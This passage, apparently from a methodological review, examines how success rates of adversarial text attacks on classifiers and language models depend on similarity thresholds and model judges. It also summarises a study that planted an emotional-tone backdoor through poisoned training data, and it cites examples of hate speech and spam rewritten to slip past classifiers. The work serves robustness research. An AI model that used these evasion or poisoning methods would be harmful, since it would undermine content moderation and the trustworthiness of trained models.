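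TFAdjusted applied the thresholds during its search, so it could look for other wordings, but it usually found none. In ten randomly chosen attacks on film reviews, TextFooler succeeded nine times and TFAdjusted only once. Some of the lost successes were clearly bad, such as one that changed "why either is impossible" to "why either is conceivable". But TFAdjusted also failed on a review in which TextFooler had changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept.

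To find out which constraint mattered most, Morris and colleagues removed them one at a time. The table gives the success rate in each case:

| Constraints | Yelp | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| No grammar check | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 15.4% | 9.0% |
| No sentence threshold | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% | 44.4% | 31.2% |
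| No word threshold | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% | 82.7% | 69.8% |

(The paper gives the MNLI rate with all three constraints as 14.3% here and 14.8% in its main results.)

The word threshold made by far the biggest difference. Without it, the attack succeeded on more than half the texts in every dataset, even with a sentence threshold of 0.98, and on IMDB the attack did slightly better than the original TextFooler. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that replacing one word barely changes a sentence's vector, even when the new word fits badly.

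### Better searches or looser constraints

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack. The two attacks also had different constraints, so the higher rate alone does not show that TextFooler searched better. According to Morris and colleagues, TextFooler's word threshold was 0.5 and the genetic attack's was 0.75.

They separated the two explanations by running both searches under the same constraints on 1,000 short film reviews:

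| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | TextFooler's | 10.6% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search did better under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's reported lead came from its looser constraints. The gap of 1.4 points under the strict constraints is small enough to be chance. Changing the search affected the success rate by at most 4 points, compared with more than 80 for changing the constraints. TextFooler's search still has the practical advantage of needing far fewer queries.

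Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, extended the comparison to ten searches and three sources of replacement words. One source was counter-fitted vectors and another was WordNet. The third was HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning. They set every similarity threshold to 0.9, but a word threshold applied only to the counter-fitted vectors. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the ten searches against BERT:

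| Dataset | Counter-fitted vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 29.9–47.2% | 53.7–74.9% | 72.3–96.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.0–21.8% | 53.4–65.8% | 48.8–82.4% |
| SNLI | 18.3–20.1% | 46.2–52.6% | 68.4–89.4% |

The worst search with WordNet words beat the best search with words from counter-fitted vectors on all three datasets. On Yelp with counter-fitted vectors, replacing words in random order succeeded 29.9% of the time, compared with 33.7% for replacing them in order of importance, as TextFooler does. When a paper introduces a new search and a new source of words together, it is easy to credit the search with an improvement that came from the words.

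Beam search, which keeps the few most promising versions of a text at each step, usually did at least as well as the genetic search. The genetic search used more queries than the widest beam search in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one.

### The chance that every change is valid

Attacks often change several words, and one bad change can be enough to spoil the meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) used ratings of individual word changes to estimate how many attacks are valid. They counted an attack as valid only if every change in it preserved the meaning.

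Mechanical Turk workers saw 100 word changes from each of four attacks, with a few words of context, and rated from 1 to 7 whether each change preserved the meaning. A change counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5, or "somewhat agree". TextFooler had 24 valid changes out of 100, PWWS 13, BERT-Attack 7 and BAE 3.

Let $p$ be the probability that a change is valid. If the changes are independent, the probability that two changes are both valid is $p \times p$, and for $i$ changes it is $p^i$. Attacks differ in how many words they change, so the next step is to average over them. If $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change exactly $i$ words, and $N$ is the most words that any attack changes, then

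$$P(\text{valid}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, p^i.$$

For TextFooler, $p$ is 0.24. An attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time, but one that changes three words is valid only 1.4% of the time. The shares of attacks in this example are invented:

| Words changed | Share of attacks | Chance that all changes are valid | Valid attacks, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 24% | 2.4% |
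| 2 | 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 30% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 40% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| All attacks | 100% | n/a | 4.1% |

Based on how many words the attacks actually changed, Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid, with slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. They conclude that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning. More than half of the valid attacks come from the 10% of attacks that change a single word.

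The main weakness of this estimate is that it assumes each change is valid independently of the others. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too high, partly because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes even if each is acceptable alone. But valid changes may also cluster in certain texts, such as those with many words that have close synonyms. In the extreme case, 24% of texts would contain only valid changes and the rest only invalid ones, so 24% of attacks would be valid. The sample of 100 ratings is also small, so the true value of $p$ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.32, which would put the result in the invented example between about 2% and 7%.

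The definition of "valid" is also strict, since one changed detail disqualifies a whole text even if its label is still clear.

### What a word threshold of 0.5 does

Hauser and colleagues added a search-time word threshold of 0.5, the lenient value that TextFooler already uses, to the three attacks that have none. They attacked BERT on AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words:

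| Attack | AG News, original | AG News, word threshold 0.5 | Yelp, original | Yelp, word threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% | 92.23% | 33.26% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% | 93.47% | 49.53% |
| BAE | 14.27% | 0.32% | 31.50% | 0.41% |

BAE almost never succeeded under the stricter thresholds because few replacement words met all its conditions. Each had to be among BERT's suggestions, have a vector similar enough to the original word's, and keep the sentence's similarity to the original above 0.936.

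Hauser and colleagues then made TextFooler compare every version with the original text, instead of with the previous version as TextAttack does, and raised the thresholds:

| Sentence compared with | Word threshold | Sentence threshold | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no sentence check) | 0.5 | None | 88.79% | 91.40% |
| Previous version | 0.5 | 0.878 | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| Original | 0.5 | 0.878 | 24.95% | 49.22% |
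| Original | 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.52% | 42.59% |
| Original | 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.63% | 25.18% |
| Original | 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.51% | 11.09% |

The largest fall in success rate came from changing which text the attack uses for comparison, while keeping the same pair of thresholds. On AG News, this change lowers the rate from 85% to 25%. The usual sentence check lowers it by only 4 points compared with no check. A paper that reports only "a minimum similarity of 0.878" therefore omits the choice of comparison text, which can affect the success rate more than the threshold does.

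### Training on invalid examples

To make a model more robust, researchers often add successful attacks to its training data with the original labels, which is called adversarial training. This can teach the model wrong labels if an attack changed the text's meaning. For example, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The new text is arguably no longer positive, but adversarial training would teach the model that it is.

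Morris and colleagues ran both attacks on the 9,595 short film reviews in a training set. TextFooler produced 7,382 altered reviews and TFAdjusted only 825. They added each set to a copy of the original data and trained BERT five times on each copy. Adding TextFooler's reviews lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. TextFooler's set was also about nine times larger, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference in accuracy came from the quality of the examples.

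Neither set made the model significantly more robust to either attack. Alzantot and colleagues had also found no benefit from adversarial training, but Jin and colleagues reported one. Morris and colleagues found that robustness varied a lot between training runs, and suggested that Jin and colleagues may have trained a single model and happened to see an improvement.

Later adversarial training with strict constraints had better results. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) designed a fast attack, A2T, for such training. They generated new examples before every pass through the training data to target the model's current weaknesses, whereas Morris and colleagues had used one fixed set. Training this way cut the attack's success rate by up to 70% and also helped against attacks the model hadn't trained on.

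Yoo and Qi also compared two sources of replacement words. Training with counter-fitted words could improve accuracy on ordinary text or on text from other sources, while training with BERT's suggestions tended to lower both. BERT's suggestions are more likely to change the meaning, and the attacks were otherwise alike, so this is better evidence that poor substitutes do harm.

Hauser and colleagues found that training on a large number of altered texts doesn't guarantee that a model becomes more resistant to attack. They used TextFooler to generate 103,026 examples from AG News and 179,335 from Yelp, then trained new models on them. TextFooler's success rate fell from 84.99% to 56.20% on AG News but rose from 90.47% to 95.12% on Yelp.

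Hauser and colleagues' own defence creates training examples without running an attack. During training, it replaces up to 40% of the most important words in each text with random words whose cosine similarity to the original is above 0.5, and adds the result to the training data. This lowered TextFooler's success rate to 52.37% on AG News and 29.79% on Yelp. Training on AG News took about five and a half hours, compared with 45 hours for the model trained on TextFooler's examples. Hauser and colleagues admit that a text with 40% of its words randomly replaced may not be valid either, but say the defence has to allow as much change as the attacks do.

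They then added a step that runs when the model is in use. The system makes eight versions of each incoming text by replacing random words, runs the model on all of them, and adds up the scores for each label. An attack that depends on a few exact words often fails when some of them change. TextFooler's success rate fell to 3.93% on AG News and 4.37% on Yelp, while accuracy on ordinary text dropped by less than one percentage point.

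These last two figures have the same limitation as a post-hoc filter. The attacks searched for texts that fool the model alone, and the researchers added the extra step afterwards. A real attacker would query the whole system and could search for texts that still fool the model after the random replacements. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this and expect such an attack to be difficult, but they didn't test it.

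### How robust BERT is

Hauser and colleagues agree with Morris and colleagues that existing thresholds are too low, but object to 0.9 and 0.98. At those values, people agreed *on average* that a change preserves meaning. Many changes can still be good when the average is below "agree", and raters did accept some with lower scores. A threshold of 0.9 discards all of these, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

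Strict thresholds can also let through invalid attacks. Chiang and Lee found that such thresholds favour replacing a word with another form of the same word, and some of these changes break the grammar. The share of texts on which a valid attack exists could therefore be higher or lower than TFAdjusted's success rates of 5% to 15%.

Success rates fall steeply once the constraints become reasonable, which is the argument for BERT's robustness. At a word threshold of 0.8 and a sentence threshold of 0.9, which Hauser and colleagues don't consider particularly strict, TextFooler succeeded on only 7.51% of news stories and 11.09% of Yelp reviews. But a search can fail even when a successful wording exists. With thresholds of 0.9 and counter-fitted words, the searches that Yoo and colleagues compared still fooled BERT on 17% to 47% of texts.

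*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) examined texts made by replacing words in long film reviews. For 89.9% of the reviews, at least one of these texts fooled BERT. Yet for 90.66% of the reviews, BERT resisted random replacements more than 90% of the time. Texts that fool the model are rare but exist for most reviews, so random changes will seldom produce one, while an attacker who searches will often find one. The 89.9% is a raw rate because it counts any text built from allowed replacements, whether or not a reader would accept it.

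The title *BERT is Robust!* is therefore too strong. The paper's conclusion, that BERT is a lot more robust than research on attacks suggests, fits the evidence better. Even this conclusion applies only to attacks that swap individual words, and Morris and colleagues left open how BERT would do against paraphrases that preserve the meaning. A low success rate can also be enough for some attackers. At TFAdjusted's 5.3%, a spammer with 1,000 messages would get about 53 past the filter.

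### Reporting more than one threshold

A paper can report success rates across a range of thresholds instead of choosing one. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) does this for attacks on models that describe images. The attack tries to make a model describe an altered picture as if it were a chosen target picture. The main results count a success when the two descriptions have a similarity above 0.5, and an appendix plots the success rates of two attacks on 19 models at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Similarity here measures how well the attack worked, not how much of the original survived, but the same kind of plot would suit text attacks.

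Plotting success rate against the threshold can show that two attacks switch rank as the threshold rises. Suppose one attack succeeds 90% of the time at a threshold of 0.7 and 20% at 0.95, while another succeeds 60% of the time at 0.7 and 40% at 0.95. A paper that reports only one of these thresholds would hide the switch. Researchers should also state whether they applied the threshold during the attack's search or afterward. They can draw a post-hoc curve from a single run, but a search-time curve requires a new run of the attack at each threshold.

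Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, avoid a similarity threshold altogether. They argue that no easy method can find a cut-off that guarantees the label still applies, especially in tasks as subtle as judging whether news is credible. Their benchmark, BODEGA, gives each altered text a score:

$$\text{BODEGA} = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic} \times \text{character}.$$

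Confusion is 1 if the model's answer changed and 0 if it didn't. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The character score is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits between the two texts to the length of the longer one. A text that changed the answer, with a semantic score of 0.7 and a character score of 0.9, scores 1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. An attack's overall score is the average over all texts, with failures counted as zero.

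Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks on four classifiers for each of four tasks related to misinformation. These are some of the results for spotting strongly partisan news, averaged over the classifiers. The similarity scores cover only the texts on which the answer changed:

| Attack | Answers changed | Semantic | Character | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
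| SCPN | 82% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Genetic | 81% | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| DeepWordBug | 33% | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

SCPN, which paraphrases whole sentences, changed slightly more of the classifier's answers than the genetic attack, but its texts had almost nothing in common with the originals. It would rank second by raw success rate, but its BODEGA score is zero. The share of changed answers only approximates a raw attack success rate, because these tests also include texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

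Multiplying the scores also creates problems. An attack that changes 90% of answers with a semantic score of 0.5 gets the same combined score as one that changes 50% of answers with a semantic score of 0.9, if their character scores are equal. The character score also penalizes good paraphrases for using different words. And small changes can score well even if they alter a fact. In one fact-checking example, the evidence said that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film, and BERT-Attack changed the year in the claim from 1986 to 1987. The classifier's answer correctly changed, but the edit still has a character score above 0.99 because it altered only one character.

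Przybyła and colleagues checked the score against human judgment by examining the 20 highest-scoring texts from each task in BERT-Attack's runs against the weakest of the four classifiers. They judged that 82.5% kept the original meaning, allowing for small changes and for larger ones in unimportant sentences of long texts. None of the 20 propaganda texts failed, compared with one for partisan news, five for fact-checking and eight for Twitter rumours. The failure rate is probably higher among texts with lower scores.

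People competing on a score have a reason to exploit its weaknesses. A 2024 competition on attacking credibility classifiers ranked entries by their BODEGA score, and *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes one team's attempt to maximise that score. An attack built this way will benefit from any change in meaning that BLEURT fails to detect.

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) also uses the BODEGA score but notes that its three parts can be read separately to show trade-offs. Przybyła and colleagues suggest weighting the parts differently for each kind of text, since one changed word matters more in a short claim than in a long article. People would have to judge which changes are acceptable to choose these weights, as they did for the thresholds set by Morris and colleagues.

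## Thresholds and model judges in attacks on large language models

Several recent studies have replaced similarity scores with a model judge, which compares the two texts and returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict. A judge's score needs a cut-off, as cosine similarity does, and the judge is sometimes wrong.

### Why model judges replaced embedding scores

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, compared raw success rates with the rates that remained after people, or GPT-4, had rejected texts that no longer meant the same as the original:

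| Attack | Raw success rate | Average BERTScore | Valid, by human judgment | Valid, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 99.6% | 95.1 | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 96.0 | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| FGA | 94.3% | 95.3 | 28.8% | 35.3% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 94.7 | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| A2T | 80.1% | 95.7 | 45.2% | 39.7% |

BAE had the highest raw rate but the lowest valid rate, and A2T had the lowest raw rate but the highest valid rate. The average BERTScores differ by only 1.3 points, so they don't reflect this reversal. GPT-4 came much closer to the human figures, though it was 6.5 points more lenient than people on FGA and 5.5 points stricter on A2T.

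Embedding scores can also rank pairs of texts in the wrong order, which no cut-off can fix. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) compared a sentence that calls a project a complete success with one that calls it a complete failure. The pair had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the Universal Sentence Encoder and a BERTScore of 0.96, but GPT-4o rated their similarity 1 on a scale of 1 to 10. A spam message and a rewrite that the researchers considered good enough for a spammer's purposes scored lower on both embedding measures, at 0.29 and 0.83.

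Running GPT-4 on every candidate during a search would be slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues trained a cheaper judge. They had GPT-4 score about 13,700 altered texts from 1 to 5 for sameness of meaning, with a short explanation each time, and fine-tuned TinyLlama, a small open model, to do the same. They then added different constraints to four attacks during the search. These are the average results on short film reviews, with GPT-4 deciding which successes were valid:

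| Constraint during the search | Raw success rate | Valid success rate | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack's own | 86.2% | 25.6% | 2.9 |
| Sentence encoder, at least 0.90 | 25.6% | 12.9% | 3.4 |
| Sentence encoder, at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 7.3 |
| BERTScore, at least 0.95 | 22.9% | 9.1% | 8.1 |
| Small judge, at least 2 | 74.1% | 27.1% | 26.7 |
| Small judge, at least 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% | 34.1 |
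| Small judge, at least 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% | 64.9 |

With the encoder's cut-off at 0.95, about three quarters of the successes were valid, about the same share as with the judge's cut-off at 3. But the encoder rejected so many good candidates that the attacks found less than a tenth as many valid texts as with the judge. The comparison somewhat favours the small judge, because it was trained on GPT-4's scores and GPT-4 also graded the results.

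The small judge also accepted some strange writing. Without it, TextFooler changed "the greatest movie ever" to "the worst movie ever". With it, the attack produced "the noblest movie ever", which is still praise. But BAE, using the same judge, changed "it really wasn't worth seeing" to "it almost wasn't needed seeing", which is unnatural and has a different meaning.

### Why agreement within one point is a weak test

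To show that model judges are reliable, Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4's scores were within one point of the human scores 99% of the time. The scores matched exactly 72% of the time.

A one-point margin is wide on a five-point scale. Two judges who picked scores at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, because 13 of the 25 equally likely pairs of scores differ by at most one. Agreement is even more likely when most texts get low scores. In TextFooler's attack on a BERT model that classifies long film reviews, the small judge gave 80.8% of the altered texts a 1 or a 2. Someone who gave every text a 2 without reading it would be within one point of the small judge's score at least 80.8% of the time.

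One point can also decide whether an attack counts as a success. These are the results for that BERT model at different cut-offs on the small judge's score:

| Attack | Raw success rate | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 100.0% | 57.5% | 19.2% |
| PWWS | 94.5% | 45.2% | 20.6% |
| BAE | 100.0% | 16.4% | 1.4% |

Suppose people had scored these texts exactly as the small judge did, and another judge always scored one point higher, up to the maximum of 5. That judge would agree with people within one point every time. Yet at a cut-off of 3 it would report a success rate of 57.5% for TextFooler, three times the human figure. The choice of cut-off also affects the comparison between attacks, since TextFooler's 12-point lead over PWWS at a cut-off of 2 is gone at 3. (The figures fit a sample of only 73 reviews, in which case the two attacks differ by a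 single text at the higher cut-off.)

Zhou and colleagues also ran a Mann–Whitney test and found no significant difference between GPT-4's scores and the human ones. This test compares two sets of scores overall, not text by text, so a judge could pass it by giving the right number of high scores to the wrong texts. A more useful measure would be how often the judge and the human raters put a text on the same side of the cut-off.

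### A ten-point scale with a gap in it

Sultana and colleagues built the judge into their attacks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which they had prompted to recognise spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. Their Dynamic Deceptor (DyDec) uses one language model to explain the classifier's decision, write instructions for a rewrite, carry them out, and score the result for similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The simpler Static Deceptor (StaDec) skips the first two steps and uses fixed instructions. Either attack succeeds if, within eight rounds of feedback, it produces a misclassified text that reaches the similarity cut-off.

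The cut-off was 7 when GPT-4o did the scoring and 6 when Llama did. Llama gave dissimilar pairs a 1 or a 2 and similar ones a 6 or more, and never used 3, 4 or 5. Any cut-off from 3 to 6 therefore accepts the same texts. DyDec's success rates against Llama fit this pattern:

| Texts | Cut-off of 5 | Cut-off of 6 | Cut-off of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 62.9% | 63.5% | 40.6% |
| Hate speech | 98.9% | 98.9% | 96.6% |
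| Toxic comments | 88% | 86% | 80% |
| Fake news | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Raising the cut-off from 5 to 6 changed almost nothing, but raising it from 6 to 7 removed about a third of the successes on text-message spam. Sultana and colleagues compared only 5 and 7 and concluded that the attack works consistently across thresholds, which holds for hate speech and fake news but not for the spam messages.

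With GPT-4o, the same change from 5 to 7 lowered the success rate on fake news from 70.9% to 59.5% but raised it slightly on spam and hate speech. A stricter cut-off can't add successes to a fixed set of results, so the increases must come from differences between runs, as Sultana and colleagues say. These differences can reach six points. At a cut-off of 7, they report two success rates against GPT-4o for toxic comments, 75% and 69%, and two for fake news, 65.5% and 59.5%. A change of five or six points in one run is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the cut-off.

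The checker's mistakes may matter more than the cut-off. Against Llama, StaDec did better than DyDec on both sets of spam. Sultana and colleagues read the results and found that many of StaDec's messages were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them, but the Llama checker had rated them very similar. They recommend using GPT-4o as the checker instead.

The problem with GPT-4o was instead that some rewrites kept the topic but removed what had made the original label correct. One tweet scored a person out of ten and called them an insulting name, which the rewrite replaced with "this person". A classifier that no longer labels the rewritten tweet hateful may well be right. In a fake news example, the rewrite changed the claim that a congressman was "responsible for" a loan guarantee to the claim that he "supported" it, which someone would have to fact-check separately.

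Sultana and colleagues acknowledge this "neutralizing" effect, but it also affects their evidence that the attack carries over to other models. All the successful hate speech rewrites also got past a classifier that was not used in the attack. If many of those texts were no longer hateful, any good classifier would let them through.

### Inducing hallucinations with reworded questions

Sharma and colleagues applied their mutual entailment test to every finished attack. The model received the same document however the question was worded, so a retrieval error can't explain a change in its answer. In one example, the question was about the "original purpose" of a warehouse in Duisburg, and Gemma 3 1B correctly answered that it was a granary. When the question was reworded to ask for the "initial intent behind the creation" of the building, the model answered that it was to transform the technology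 of concrete silos. The document mentions that the building had this effect, but not that anyone intended it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged both the questions and the answers. An attack succeeded if it started from a question that the target model had answered faithfully, changed it into an equivalent question, and produced an answer that failed at least one of five tests of faithfulness. The published figure is the valid attack success rate, in which "valid" means that the judge found the two questions equivalent.

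The questions came from three collections. FailSafeQA uses long financial filings, ANAH-v2 covers general topics, and the part of FaithEval used here has documents written to contradict common knowledge. The table gives success rates for versions of SECA, the sentence-rewriting attack. The attack could use the model's probabilities against the first five models, but relied on the judge's scores against the others.

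| Model | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 55.3% | 18.6% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 14.6% | 20.0% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.3% | 24.4% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2% | 31.2% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 20.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.0% | 14.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 25.0% | 22.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.0% | 24.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-chat | 16.3% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
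| MiniMax M2.1 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 57.1% |

Larger models weren't consistently harder to attack, although none of these models is near the frontier in late 2026. For most of them, attack success rates were highest on FaithEval, probably because the model has to follow the document even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. An answer can therefore be true but unfaithful to the document. In one example, the document said that a cancer spread by bites among Tasmanian devils isn't infectious, and the attack counted as a success when MiniMax called the disease a transmissible cancer.

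The percentages suggest about 50 questions per model and collection, although the captions give 100. If so, GPT-5-mini's 70.3% would be 26 of 37 questions, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

Attacks that swapped single words did much worse. GCG never succeeded on more than 27.3% of questions, and AutoDAN, another attack adapted from jailbreaking, never on more than 10.7%. SRA reached 81.5% on one model, but it appends up to three tokens to the question instead of rewording it. In one case, an added "A" led Llama 3.2 1B to treat the question as multiple choice and invent a list of options. Sharma and colleagues count such additions as leaving the meaning unchanged, but they include SRA as a separate probe and say its rates aren't strictly comparable with the others.

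### What the entailment test removed

When Sharma and colleagues ran GCG at six cosine thresholds, the entailment test rejected most of the successes at every one. The published percentages fit these counts:

| Cosine threshold | Gemma 3 1B: raw successes | Gemma 3 1B: passed | Llama 3.2 1B: raw successes | Llama 3.2 1B: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 15 of 15 | 1 | 13 of 13 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 14 of 14 | 2 | 12 of 12 | 1 |
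| 0.85 | 14 of 14 | 1 | 13 of 13 | 1 |
| 0.90 | All | 0 | 13 of 13 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 14 of 15 | 1 | 12 of 13 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 12 of 15 | 3 | 10 of 12 | 2 |

Each model had its highest final rate at the strictest threshold, 0.99, which Sharma and colleagues chose for their main experiments. A plausible reason for the higher rate is that with a loose threshold, the search stops at the first wording that breaks the model. It finds one almost at once, and that wording usually changes the question. The strictest threshold makes the search continue among wordings closer to the original.

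But the evidence for this is thin. Across both models, 5 of 27 attacks passed at 0.99, compared with about 10 of 136 at the other five thresholds combined. The difference is suggestive, but the same questions presumably recur at every threshold, so the 136 attacks aren't independent tests. One success more or fewer would also change either model's rate at 0.99 by seven or eight percentage points.

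The paper also reports a "rejection rate", which its caption defines as the share of raw successes that the entailment test rejected. The printed numbers are instead the raw rate minus the final rate, which equals that share only when the raw rate is 100%. At a threshold of 0.99, the paper gives 60% for Gemma and 66.7% for Llama. By the caption's definition, the test rejected 9 of 12 successes for Gemma (75%) and 8 of 10 for Llama (80%). The strictest threshold still has the lowest rejection rate, but most of the successes it let through failed the entailment test.

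Stricter thresholds don't always help. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, raising the encoder's cut-off to 0.95 lowered the valid success rate from 25.6% to 3.5%, because the attacks found hardly anything that passed. Sharma and colleagues' search still fooled the model on at least 80% of questions at 0.99, which left plenty of successes for the final test. The best threshold therefore depends on how many ways of fooling the model remain after the threshold removes the most distant candidates.

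### What counted as a hallucination

Sharma and colleagues had a language model sort the failures into five types. One answer could have several faults:

| Fault | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR, open models | SECA, open models | SRA | PAIR, commercial services | SECA, commercial services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined or hedged | 45.5% | 39.6% | 44.3% | 56.4% | 33.2% | 23.4% | 22.7% |
| Unsupported content | 9.1% | 6.2% | 8.5% | 5.9% | 8.9% | 19.6% | 10.7% |
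| Misread the document | 18.2% | 20.8% | 21.7% | 21.3% | 21.9% | 15.9% | 10.7% |
| Faulty reasoning | 27.3% | 18.8% | 30.2% | 17.6% | 23.9% | 35.5% | 28.7% |
| Didn't do the task | 9.1% | 8.3% | 16.0% | 12.2% | 27.1% | 13.1% | 8.0% |

(PAIR is an attack in which one language model keeps revising the question in response to a judge's feedback.)

Made-up content, which is what many people would take "hallucination" to mean, was among the less common faults. Against the open models, the most common result was a refusal to answer or a hedged answer. Several of these attacks were designed to produce that result, using wordings that made the phrase "Unable to answer" more likely. Such an answer is a failure if the document contains the information, but a user can recognise it far more easily than an invented fact.

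The last column adds up to only 80.8%, so the model that sorted those failures assigned none of the five faults to at least 19% of them. Since the judge had already marked every failure as unfaithful, the two models' labels must conflict for a fair number of answers.

### How far people agreed with the judge

Two people checked 150 examples using the same instructions as the judge. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. The judge's agreement with the two people on whether the questions were equivalent was 0.68 and 0.64, about as high as their agreement with each other (0.63). Its agreement with them on whether an answer was a hallucination was higher, at 0.80 and 0.86.

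Both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pairs lower kappa, but only wrongly accepted pairs inflate a success rate. One person agreed with 81.5% of the judge's findings of equivalence and 75.0% of its findings of hallucination. The other agreed with 89.3% and 86.8%. An attack succeeds only if both findings are right. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the first person would confirm about 61% of the attacks judged successful (0.815 × 0.750), and the second about 78%.

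The share could be lower in practice because successful attacks, unlike the 150 examples, aren't a random sample. A search for questions that make a model fail will tend to find ones whose meaning has changed. One published successful attack changed a request for "the total number of shares of common stock" to "the total number per share". Llama 3.1 8B had answered the original question correctly but said it couldn't answer the new one, which is reasonable because the new question doesn't make sense.

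Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also one of the models under attack, so it sometimes judged its own answers. Sharma and colleagues checked for bias and found that its hallucination verdicts matched the human ones about equally well on its own answers and on GPT-5-nano's. The same judge also guided the search in the attacks on commercial services, so the search could have come to exploit its mistakes. A random sample from all the attacks wouldn't reveal this.

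### When moving the cut-off changes little

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) attacked the confidence that a model states along with its answer, such as "B, 80%". They made small changes to exam-style questions, including synonyms, typos and deleted words, and rejected any change that lowered the text's cosine similarity to the original below 0.8. Reducing the cut-off to 0.4 changed the results little.

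Loosening a limit only helps attacks that it was blocking, and the old limit probably seldom blocked these. They stop as soon as the model's answer changes, and changing a few words barely moves a sentence encoder's score. Many attempts failed instead because the changes didn't affect the model. The version based on TextFooler lowered the model's stated confidence on only 29.3% of questions.

This stability doesn't show that the altered questions were valid. If a cut-off of 0.8 rejects little more than one of 0.4, it does little to preserve meaning. Sultana and colleagues used the same encoder to score the sentences about the successful and the failed project, and that pair would pass at 0.8.

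In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants through a model's training data. They rewrote about 1% of the training instructions in an emotional tone and paired them with a fixed reply. The trained model gave that reply to emotional requests and behaved normally otherwise. They counted an attack as successful if the model's output had a BERTScore above 0.85 against the planted reply. The success rate was over 99% on all four main models and barely changed when the cut-off varied between 0.80 and 0.90.

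The scores explain why the cut-off on the output hardly matters. When the backdoor worked, the output was nearly identical to the planted reply and scored close to 1. When it didn't, the model wrote an ordinary answer, which scored about 0.46. With nothing much in between, any cut-off from 0.5 to 0.95 should give almost the same rate. One can check this against another attack in the same study, which succeeded 89.95% of the time on Llama 2. If every success scored 1 and every failure 0.46, the average would be

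$$0.8995 \times 1 + 0.1005 \times 0.46 = 0.946,$$

and the published average is 0.947.

The study also sets a cut-off of 0.8 for the similarity between an original instruction and its emotional rewrite, but as described, this cut-off has no effect. Liu and colleagues generated eight rewrites of each instruction and used the one most similar to the original, whether or not it scored at least 0.8.

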